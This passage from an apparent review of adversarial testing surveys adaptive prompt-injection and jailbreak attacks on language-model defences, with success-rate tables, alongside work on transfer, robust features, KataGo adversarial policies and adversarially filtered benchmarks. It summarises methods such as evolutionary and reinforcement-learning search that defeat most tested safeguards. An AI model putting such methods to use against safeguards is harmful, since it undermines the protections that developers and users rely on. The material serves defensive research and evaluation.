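- **Evolutionary search**, in which a language model keeps revising the most promising attempts.
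- **People**, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

Each defence faced only one or two of these attacks, chosen as the most likely to work. Against most of the twelve defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. For example, the reported attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, was 2%, and evolutionary search raised it to 96%. Reinforcement learning reached 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks.

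The table compares AgentDojo's fixed attack with the evolutionary search, which could use up to 800 queries per task. AgentDojo is a benchmark of office and travel tasks for agents, and the researchers used 80 of its scenarios.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
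| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Spotlighting marks trusted text to distinguish it from the rest, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The next four are separate filters that look for attacks. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's real request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions both times.

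The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so it couldn't have shown whether any defence helped. With the search, attack success rates range from 47% to 81%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the two prompting defences add no robustness. That fits the results for Gemini, but on GPT-5 Mini Spotlighting cut the rate from 75% to 47%. The choice of scenarios can't easily explain that drop, although the search's results vary a good deal from run to run. The researchers expect that a bigger budget would also beat GPT-5 Mini, so Spotlighting may slow an attacker without stopping one.

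PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but with it Gemini completed only 39% of ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defence.

A further experiment measured how much knowing the defence helps an attacker. Against MELON on a Llama model, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacking model had no information about the defence. The rate rose to 95% when the attacking model had a full description of MELON, so secrecy gave some protection here, though not much.

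Together, the human attackers beat every challenge, including the 29 scenarios that the evolutionary search also attempted. The search succeeded on 69% of those. But hundreds of people might try a scenario, while the search had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29, and the search did better than two of them. The participants also didn't know which defences they faced, so they could adapt only to what they saw the agent do.

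A search can also find faults in the scoring instead of the defence. Against a defence called StruQ, the attacking model got a high score by exploiting language models' tendency to echo repeated text, so the score didn't measure StruQ's security. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all the successful attacks by hand, and in the competition human judges ruled on appeals.

### More knowledge or more attempts

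Adaptive attackers usually get more attempts than fixed ones, so some of the difference in their success rates may come from the extra attempts. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, separated the effect of extra attempts from that of adaptation. They gave an attacking model ten attempts at each of 300 harmful requests and compared the results with one attempt from a benchmark. The results are for a small Qwen model.

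| Defence | One fixed attempt | Up to ten adaptive attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% |

The self-reminder adds a note about safety to the prompt. The layered defence combines this reminder with Spotlighting and has the model review its answer before releasing it.

On a sample of 100 requests, the researchers hid the model's replies from the attacker, which was told only that each attempt had failed. The attacker still succeeded on 70 requests with no defence and 41 with the layered defence. Most of the rise therefore came from trying again, and reading the replies added little. This attacker was a small model, and a more capable one might benefit more from the replies.

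The fixed test ranked the defences correctly on Qwen but put two of them in the wrong order on the other model, a small Llama. A developer who relied on the test could have picked the weaker defence.

The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks depends heavily on the attacker's search. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, on another small Qwen model, the success rate of the best attack, averaged over several defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. This rise is much smaller than most of those Nasr and colleagues found.

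### Refusal and robustness in two Claude models

Newer, more capable models resist much better. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, on 7,826 harmful requests. The figures below come from a later revision of the study, which first appeared in June 2026. An attempt counts as a success only if at least four of five judge models classify the reply as harmful.

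| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Adaptive search | 8.5% | 5.0% |
| Adaptive search, answered attempts only | 10.1% | 9.7% |

The comparison slightly exaggerates the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks, because each request appeared in six fixed disguises and the first row gives the success rate per disguise. Even if every success involved a different request, the disguises would have worked on only about 1% of requests to Opus 4.8, far below 8.5%.

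The last row is why Franco warns that refusal and robustness are different quantities. Across the persuasion and search attacks, Opus 4.8 gave some reply to 91% of attempts and Fable 5 to only 56%. An empty reply can't be harmful, so a model that often declines to answer gets a better score. Among the attempts that got a reply, the search worked about equally well on both models.

The unadjusted figure seems right for a claim about the model as it stands, since an attacker who gets an empty reply has failed. The adjusted figure is more useful for predicting what would happen if Anthropic made Fable 5 more willing to answer. However, it compares the two models on attempts that may differ, and if Fable 5 refused the most dangerous ones, those it answered would not be a fair sample.

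The revision adds a newer model, Fable 5.1. A single persuasive rewording worked on it 7.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% on Fable 5. Franco used a newer attacking model for this round, so the size of the change is uncertain, but the result is still a good reason not to assume that a claim of security about one version holds for the next. None of these tests included the filters and monitoring that companies add around a model, which would probably lower the rates.

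### Is the assumed attacker too powerful?

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether each defence works, not how much computing power it would take to beat. A railway might object that nobody would use that much to get an improper refund.

The successful attacks took few attempts, however. When the evolutionary search succeeded, it needed a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. In Franco's study, most successes came within the first two rounds of revision. Attackers don't always need inside knowledge either. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used altered images to fool six commercial models 22–100% of the time without access to the models' internals.

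The standard for a powerful attacker also changes quickly. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that human attackers have nearly run out of prompt injections that work on some of the best models. Fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from a public competition work on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Yet teams of AI agents that shared notes could still reliably trick models that had seemed robust, and every model tested was much less resistant to stronger attacking models. The injected instructions asked for harmless but irrelevant actions, and the researchers switched off Gemini's external safeguards, so these results don't show how often a real product would do harm.

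The objection does hold when a security claim states a limit, such as ten messages per attacker. An attack that needs 110 messages to the live chatbot doesn't refute that claim, as long as attackers can't get round the limit.

### Comparing defences that faced different attacks

If each defence faces an attack designed for it, a lower success rate may only mean that the attacker did a worse job. Nasr and colleagues accept this and warn readers not to compare their figures across defences.

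AutoAttack provides a common procedure for testing image classifiers, and a public leaderboard called RobustBench collects the results. The scores are comparable because AutoAttack applies the same attacks with the same settings to every defence. But the procedure suits some defences better than others, as DENT showed. Random choices in a classifier can also make an ordinary gradient-based attack less effective, so researchers use a version of AutoAttack that averages over many runs. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026), a classifier with random starting states kept 76.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under that version, compared with 71.3% for an earlier random defence. Habibi and colleagues don't rank their result directly against RobustBench scores, because the procedures differ.

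A standard procedure therefore gives an upper limit on accuracy under attack, and a tailored attack can only lower it. A developer choosing between ten classifiers can use the standard scores to narrow the list, and should then pay someone to attack the leading candidate. The new classifier in Habibi and colleagues' study passed several extra checks for hidden gradients, which is encouraging. But since tailored attacks defeated the thirteen defences of 2020, an attack by outsiders would be more convincing.

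### If everything breaks

Several kinds of defence have held up against adaptive attackers, so a break can distinguish a bad defence from a good one.

Cryptography is the clearest case. Its formal definitions of security cover every attacker with limited computing power, and many ciphers remain secure because breaking them would take more computation than anyone can perform. Nasr and colleagues contrast these ciphers with a defence that a cluster of computers can break in 24 hours.

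*Adversarial training* has also withstood adaptive attacks, within limits. The developer searches for new adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. According to Nasr and colleagues, this gives meaningful robustness against the kinds of attack used in training, whereas training on a fixed collection of old attacks does not. When Chen and colleagues attacked defences built on top of adversarial training, accuracy fell to roughly the level that adversarial training achieves alone, but no further.

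*Certified robustness* goes further and replaces the search with a proof. A certificate says that no change up to a certain size can alter the classifier's answer on a particular input. In *randomized smoothing*, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues analysed in 2019, the classifier labels many copies of a picture with random noise added, and the most common label wins. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has a probability p above 1/2, the answer can't change under any alteration shorter than

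σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the limit is about 1.16. In a picture made of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, that allows an attacker to change every number by about 0.02.

The certificate covers every attack within the limit, including those that nobody has invented, but only for that picture and that way of measuring a change. A slight rotation can exceed the limit, and the certified label may be wrong even before an attack. Because a computer has to estimate p from a sample of noisy copies, the certificate also has a small chance of being wrong.

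Some defences for language models limit what an attack could achieve. In some agents, for example, the model plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so that text can't change the plan. Nasr and colleagues left such defences out of their study because most of the attacks would certainly have failed. The twelve defences they tested are therefore not a fair sample of all defences, though planning in advance suits only some tasks.

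*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern when an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from a model under nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This doesn't prove that the filter is secure, and a program can presumably recognize a known password far more easily than harmful advice. But it shows that the same attacker can beat some defences and not others, so a break is evidence about the defence being tested.

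### How often a failure will happen

An adaptive attack shows that a failure exists, but the failure may be too rare to matter in ordinary use. More attacks can't establish whether it is, but researchers have other methods for estimating how often rare failures happen.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure, for each query in a test, the probability p that the model's answer shows the bad behaviour. They then look at how the highest p grows as the number of queries increases. Let Q(n) be the value of p that only one query in n reaches. They convert it to a score,

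ψ = −log(−log Q(n))

and assume that, for large n, ψ rises in a straight line with log n. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, gives some grounds for this. They fit the line to the ten riskiest queries in a small test and extend it to the number of queries expected in use.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has p = 0.01%, and the riskiest in 1,000 has p = 0.1%. The value of −log p has fallen by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. On a straight line, it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast is about 0.6% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 2% for the riskiest in 100,000.

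In one test, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 queries would be, and 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed badly. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

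The method assumes that the queries a model receives in use come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attacker breaks this assumption, so their forecasts apply to ordinary use but don't settle whether the model is secure against such an attacker.

A search for failures can still help estimate their frequency, through a method called *importance sampling*. The tester asks more of the questions that are likely to cause trouble, then gives each one less weight. Suppose 1% of passengers' questions concern journeys past midnight. The railway makes them half of a 1,000-question test, and the chatbot gets 50 of those 500 wrong. That is a 10% failure rate on midnight questions, so they cause errors in about 0.1% of all questions. A random sample of 1,000 questions would have contained only about ten midnight questions and one such error.

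*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) has the same goal. It first makes 12 language models waste computing resources severely, then estimates how often this would happen under a reference set of prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that importance sampling causes many failures during the test, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe. The tester also needs to know what people normally ask. If midnight journeys made up 5% of passengers' questions instead of 1%, the same 50 errors would imply a rate five times as high.

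## Whether a failure belongs to one model, to many or to the test

Suppose a red team finds a message that makes a railway's chatbot give a wrong answer about refunds. The fault may lie in that chatbot, in most chatbots, or in the answer the team expected. Three checks help to tell these apart:

- Is the expected answer right?
- Does the same message defeat *held-out models*, which played no part in choosing it?
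- Do people, or other systems, answer correctly?

No single check is enough. If every model fails a question, the models may share a weakness, or the answer key may be wrong, as it was for many of the software tasks that OpenAI audited. A person who answers correctly and can explain why helps to rule out a wrong key.

### When the checking model is wrong

A tester who changes a few pixels in a picture of a cat can be fairly sure that it still shows a cat. Text is harder, because one new word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Many attacks on language models therefore use a second model to check that the altered text means the same as the original. Let x be the original, x′ the altered text, F the tested model and S the checking model's similarity score. The attack counts as a success if

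F(x′) ≠ F(x) and S(x, x′) ≥ ε

where ε is the lowest similarity the tester accepts.

Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, points out that a search can meet both conditions by fooling the checking model (S) instead of the tested model (F). In one example, the tested model reads that two bearded men are sitting side by side and must say whether it follows that two men are sitting down. It correctly says yes. The search then changes the second sentence to "Two women are standing down", and the model correctly says that this contradicts the first. But the checking model wrongly rates the old and new versions of the second sentence as similar, so the attack records the changed answer as a failure of the tested model. Morris calls this a *second-order adversarial example*.

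In one example of a genuine failure, a film review predicts that science fiction fans will "stomp away in disgust", and a classifier correctly labels it negative. After the search replaces "disgust" with "horror" and "however" with "still", the classifier labels it positive, although the review is as hostile as before.

Morris tested how easy it is to fool two checking models, the Universal Sentence Encoder and BERTScore. The search replaced at least three words in a text with their opposites and looked for cases that the checker still rated as similar. Across nine classifiers, genuine failures were more than twice as common as these mistakes by the checker. The Universal Sentence Encoder did better than BERTScore on all nine. Swapping in opposites is only one way to change a meaning, though, so checkers may make other mistakes that this search would miss. Morris also cites a study in which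 people judged that two well-known attacks had preserved the meaning only about 65% of the time. If that is right, about a third of the failures those attacks reported may have been reasonable answers to texts whose meaning had changed.

Raising ε removes some of these false failures but also removes real ones. A better safeguard is to have someone who hasn't seen the model's answer check a sample of the failures, though people also disagree about the right answer to some questions.

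### Transfer and universal perturbations

An input *transfers* if a tester finds it by searching against one model and it then defeats another. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013, in the paper that introduced adversarial examples, that pictures altered to fool one network often fooled networks with a different design or different training data. In 2016 Nicolas Papernot, Patrick McDaniel and Ian Goodfellow used transfer against classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. They sent each service 800 queries, trained a substitute model on the replies and altered pictures to fool the substitute. Those pictures fooled Amazon's classifier 96% of the time and Google's 89%.

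A *universal perturbation* is a single change that makes a model fail on most inputs. Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed in 2017 that adding one faint pattern to photographs could make a standard network change its labels for most of them. A pattern they found using one network also changed more than half of the labels given by each of the other networks they tried.

If an input also makes a held-out model fail, a quirk of the original model can't be the whole explanation. The tester should confirm that the held-out model answers the unaltered input correctly and that a random change of the same size doesn't make it fail. Otherwise the failure may have nothing to do with the search. An input that doesn't transfer is harder to interpret, because two models can share a weakness and still need slightly different inputs to reveal it.

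### How many attacks it takes to defeat a group

A transfer rate describes what one input does to other models. It doesn't tell us how many inputs an attacker would need to defeat a whole group. In October 2026 Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, proposed a measure of this. For a group of M models, systemic adversarial robustness is

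(1/M) × the smallest number of inputs that together defeat at least a share 1 − δ of the models

where δ is the share that may survive.

In the earlier example of three railway chatbots, each test defeated only one of them. Defeating all three takes three tests, so the measure is 3/3 = 1. If one test defeated all three, it would be 1/3. A tester who attacked the chatbots one at a time would report a success rate of 100% in both cases. The measure therefore distinguishes models that each need a different test from models that all fail the same one, and it also covers cases in between.

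The researchers were mainly interested in *distillation*, training a model on another model's answers. They took 20 classifiers of handwritten digits and trained them all on labels from one teacher. An attacker then needed noticeably fewer inputs to defeat 85% of the group, while the success rate of attacks on individual classifiers hardly changed.

They then tested two groups of language models on harmful requests. One group had five Qwen models and one Llama model, and the other had eight models from five developers. Both groups trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1 and then on answers from Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the average number of attacks needed to defeat every model in the group.

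| Group | Original | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 models | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| 8 models | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

In a third group, made up of ten small models, systemic robustness at 85% coverage fell by 15.0% during distillation, while average individual robustness fell by 5.3%.

These figures are estimates, because nobody can try every input. At each step, the search tries to find the attack that defeats the most remaining models, then sets those models aside. Even if it found the best attack every time, its count of the attacks needed to defeat all eight models could in principle be up to about three times the true minimum (1 + ln 8). The cause of the decline is also uncertain. Training on any teacher's answers might make a model less likely to refuse, and when every model is weaker, one attack will defeat several of them more often by chance.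 A comparison with models that each learned from a different teacher would help separate this effect from a weakness inherited from a shared teacher. The experiment with digits is better evidence for inheritance, since each model's robustness stayed about the same.

### Patterns that people don't see

Shared training may explain why related models fail together, but adversarial examples also transfer between networks that different people trained separately. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that such networks learn the same patterns from the data, including some that people can't see.

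A *feature*, in their terms, is any number that a program can compute from a picture. Let y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. A feature f is *useful* if it tends to agree with the label, and *robust* if it still does after an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to each picture:

- Useful: mean of y·f(x) > 0
- Robust: mean of [ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0

Suppose ear shape gives +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, while a faint texture gives +0.1 and −0.1. Either feature alone identifies every animal. An attacker who can shift each number by 0.2 can reverse the sign of the texture but not of the ear shape. Training a classifier only for accuracy does not penalize it for using the texture.

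To test whether such patterns exist in real photographs, the researchers built a strange training set:

1. Take a picture, say of a dog, and pick a target label at random, say "cat".
2. Alter the picture slightly until an ordinary classifier calls it a cat.
3. Label it "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new classifier on these pictures alone, and test it on ordinary ones.

Most of the training labels look wrong to a person. Yet the new classifier got 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, every picture in a class had the same wrong label, so all dogs might be labelled as cats. A classifier that learned from the visible object would then get nearly everything wrong, but accuracy was still 43.7%. The invisible changes must have contained information that also holds for ordinary pictures.

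Ilyas and colleagues linked this to transfer by training five network designs on the stricter set. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from that set.

Later work confirmed the main result but narrowed the claim. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that in the version with random labels, faint traces of visible features could explain at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy. That objection is weaker against the stricter version, where visible features point to the wrong answer. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that exploit one classifier's errors and don't reflect any pattern in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist and claim only that useful, fragile patterns are enough to make models vulnerable.

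In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments. Training on ordinary adversarial examples gave accuracies of 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with fixed ones. Training on examples designed not to transfer gave 11.3% and 7.8%, about as good as guessing.

They also sorted the failures by training four more copies of a network from different random starting points and showing them each picture that had fooled the original. If the copies' answers also changed a lot, the attack had probably used a pattern in the data. If their answers barely changed, the failure belonged to one particular network. When the attacker could change each colour value by up to 3 on a scale of 0 to 255, the copies' answers barely changed for 39.6% of the successful attacks. That share fell to 14.5% with a limit of 5 and to 0.2% with a limit of 8. So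 whether a failure belongs to one model or to many depends partly on how much the attacker is allowed to change the picture.

Researchers still disagree about what the shared patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people recognize, such as a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that the patterns are less useful than they appear, because they help a classifier trained on labels but give little help to networks that learn in other ways.

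A newer explanation is based on *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. An attacker can then disturb one feature by changing others that overlap with it. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) presents this as a sufficient but not necessary cause of vulnerability. It also offers a possible reason why attacks transfer between models, which is that correlations in the data influence which features overlap. The two explanations may be compatible. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), researchers made artificial data and chose in advance which features would be robust. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the non-robust features, which left fewer features to overlap.

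### Losing at Go to a weak player

The board game Go is a clearer case, because its rules determine who won. Two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It searches ahead before each move, and the number of *visits* measures how much.

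The researchers trained an *adversary*, a second program, only to beat KataGo. It started with random moves and played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network for the move it would make in any position, but had no access to the network's internal numbers. It first faced an early, weak version of KataGo, then stronger ones, and then versions that searched more.

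The first adversary trained against KataGo beat it in 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo played without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary led KataGo to pass too early. The adversary then won because, under computer rules, territory is counted with hopeless stones still on the board, whereas people usually remove them first. One could blame the scoring, although KataGo had trained under those rules.

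After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, this adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then trained another, which won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounding the ring and capturing it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often fell only one move before the capture.

This *cyclic adversary* won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo playing with 4,096 visits per move, a level at which the researchers estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

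The adversary plays badly and loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. This is strong evidence that the researchers found a specific weakness in KataGo and hadn't simply trained a better player.

The weakness was widespread among Go programs, although the adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to use its strategy without a computer. The expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also beat Leela Zero. Other people have since used the strategy against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. A person could adapt the strategy to a new opponent better than the adversary could, because the adversary still predicted KataGo's moves.

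The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, also won a three-game match against KataGo in July 2026 (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*), but Shin received two extra stones, and KataGo could think for only 20 seconds per move (羊城晚报, 2026, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*). The former champion Ke Jie, who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2017, said in August 2026 that "playing dumb" would have beaten it (凤凰网, 2026, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*). That is plausible because many programs share the weakness, but nobody has tried it on the AlphaGo that Ke faced.

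### Three defences that didn't hold

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tests three ways of removing the weakness. The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, starts a small share of the training games from positions typical of the attack. The second runs nine rounds of training in which an adversary learns to beat KataGo and KataGo then learns to beat the adversary. The third replaces KataGo's *convolutional* network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a *vision transformer*, which can compare distant parts of the board directly.

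They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

| Defence | New adversary | Program's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 version | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 version | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
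| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" adversary uses a new trick in which KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. The other adversaries still capture a ring, though the rings differ in size and in what lies inside them. These differences are minor to people, who wouldn't find any of the rings hard to deal with.

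Testing only against the original adversary would have made the defence look successful. KataGo never lost to that adversary after training on attack positions, and after nine rounds it lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had already met. The defences also increased the computing power needed for new attacks. One adversary trained after the nine rounds won 81% of games against a program with 512 visits but only 4% when the program had 4,096. However, Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary with less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the program, so an attack still took relatively little computing power at low search settings.

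The original adversary had never played the program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network, yet it won 2.5% of their games, and an adversary with further training won most. This is evidence against the suspicion that convolutional networks were to blame because they concentrate on small patches. A likely remaining cause is learning by self-play, since a program that plays only opponents like itself may rarely encounter these positions.

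A commenter in the online discussion *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asked whether KataGo had one or two bugs that more training could fix, or whether a new adversary would always find another exploit. The evidence from 2024 falls between the two. Most of the reliable attacks were versions of the same trick, but nine rounds of training didn't cover every version. Tseng and colleagues think a much larger collection of attacks might be enough.

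### Why this differs from a diagonal sequence

No Go program plays perfectly, so each one must lose to some series of moves, just as every predictor fails on the sequence built to contradict it. If Wang and colleagues had shown only that KataGo can lose, their result would have been almost as uninformative as the predictor's failure.

But unlike the answers in a diagonal sequence, the rules of Go don't depend on what the tested program does, and a captured ring is a loss for any player. The same strategy also beats several other programs.

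Most importantly, people can avoid the failure. Tseng and colleagues aimed for a program that wouldn't make game-losing blunders that a person would avoid, and their adversaries produced such blunders in every defended program. Whether KataGo's failure counts as avoidable depends on which opponents the test includes. It does count if the test includes only opponents that amateurs can beat. If the test includes every possible opponent, KataGo's worst case is no worse than an amateur's, because a professional would beat the amateur too.

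The comparison still favours people somewhat, since nobody can train an adversary against a frozen copy of a professional player.

### What people do with the same pictures

With pictures, it's less clear that people would do better under the same conditions. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines often confuse *competence*, which is what a system knows, with *performance*, which is what it does on a particular occasion. For example, a student who knows French may fail a listening exam because the recording is too quiet. Differences in perception can also affect comparisons on images, because a network receives every pixel exactly, while human eyes miss very small changes. A person may not be fooled by such a change simply because they can't see it, even if they know no more than the network about what a cat is.

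Firestone recommended making the conditions more equal, such as by giving people the restrictions that machines have. A classifier usually has to pick a label from a fixed list, so it must label even a picture of meaningless stripes as some object. In 2019 Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone showed people 48 such pictures that had fooled a network, and asked them to guess which of two labels the machine had chosen. One was the machine's label and the other was random. People picked the machine's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. This suggests that some of the machine's answers were sensible choices from a list that had no correct label.

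Other researchers tried to mislead people directly. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues altered each picture to make several networks misclassify it, then flashed the pictures to people for less than a tenth of a second. People misidentified them more often than unaltered pictures. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit. They showed people two versions of a picture, only one of them altered so that networks would label it a cat, and asked which looked more like a cat. People chose that version more often than chance would predict, even when no colour value had changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

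These experiments weaken the claim that adversarial changes mean nothing to people, but they don't show that people and networks fail alike. Someone who finds one picture of a vase slightly more cat-like than another still sees a vase, while a network may label it a cat with high confidence. Marin Dujmović, Gaurav Malhotra and Jeffrey Bowers reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's data in 2020 and ran five experiments of their own. They found that agreement between people and networks was much weaker and more variable than Zhou and Firestone had reported, and depended on the choice of pictures and labels. For some kinds of adversarial picture, they found no agreement.

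A tester can also check for a performance problem by removing a restriction on the machine. Wang and colleagues in effect did this by giving KataGo ten million visits per move. It did better than with fewer visits but still lost most of its games, so a lack of thinking time can explain only a small part of the failure.

In 2020, the philosopher Cameron Buckner suggested another possibility, that the patterns Ilyas and colleagues found may be *artefacts* of the way a network processes a picture, rather than bugs in the network or real properties of cats. He compares them to lens flare in a photograph, which is neither an object in the scene nor a sign that the camera is broken. A naive viewer might mistake the flare for a strange light in the sky, while someone who understands cameras can use it to work out where the sun was.

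If Buckner is right, a network that relies on such a pattern may be accurate on ordinary pictures without having learned what people mean by "cat". The evidence that these patterns are of little use to networks trained in other ways fits this view. But the view is hard to test without a theory of which patterns are artefacts, and Buckner argued that nobody had one yet. Removing the patterns can also make a network less accurate on ordinary pictures. In the experiments by Crawford and colleagues, adversarial training raised accuracy from 0.7% to 61.6% when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8, but lowered it from 94.1% to 87.8% on ordinary pictures. A developer who expects no attackers might reasonably keep the fragile patterns, as long as the pictures in use resemble those in the test.

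## Questions kept because a model failed them

A tester who has found hundreds of questions that a model gets wrong can publish them as a benchmark, but part of the model's low score will come from choosing questions it had already failed. Such benchmarks are tempting when the leading models score above 90% on existing tests, because the new test is sure to be hard for at least one of them.

### Three ways to collect failures

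*Adversarial filtering* takes an existing bank of questions and removes those that a chosen model answers correctly. AFLite, introduced in *WinoGrande* (2019), aims to remove questions that a model can answer from a superficial clue. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues tried it on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020). The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The language model RoBERTa got 72.0% right when it saw only the second sentence, so many of the pairs must contain clues unrelated to the task.

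AFLite has six steps:

1. Train a language model on a small part of the bank, such as 10%, and set that part aside.
2. Use the trained model to turn each remaining question into a list of numbers.
3. Split the remaining questions at random into two parts. Train a simple classifier on the numbers from one part, and have it predict the answers in the other. Repeat this with many random splits.
4. Calculate each question's *predictability*, which is the share of these predictions that were correct.
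5. Remove the most predictable questions, up to a fixed number, as long as their predictability is above a threshold.
6. Go back to step 3, and stop when few questions are above the threshold or the bank has shrunk to a chosen size.

If the classifiers predict a question's answer correctly in 58 of 60 attempts, its predictability is 0.97, and AFLite will probably remove it early.

People can also write new questions until a model errs. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built the ANLI benchmark this way in *Adversarial NLI*. A writer received a short passage and a label, such as "definitely incorrect", and had to write a statement that fit the label but that the model would label differently. The writer saw the model's response after each attempt and had up to five attempts in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other people then checked the statements that the model had labeled differently.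 After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model, partly on the questions collected so far, and the writers tried to make that model err. Dynabench, a platform that Douwe Kiela and colleagues introduced in 2021, lets people continue this process indefinitely.

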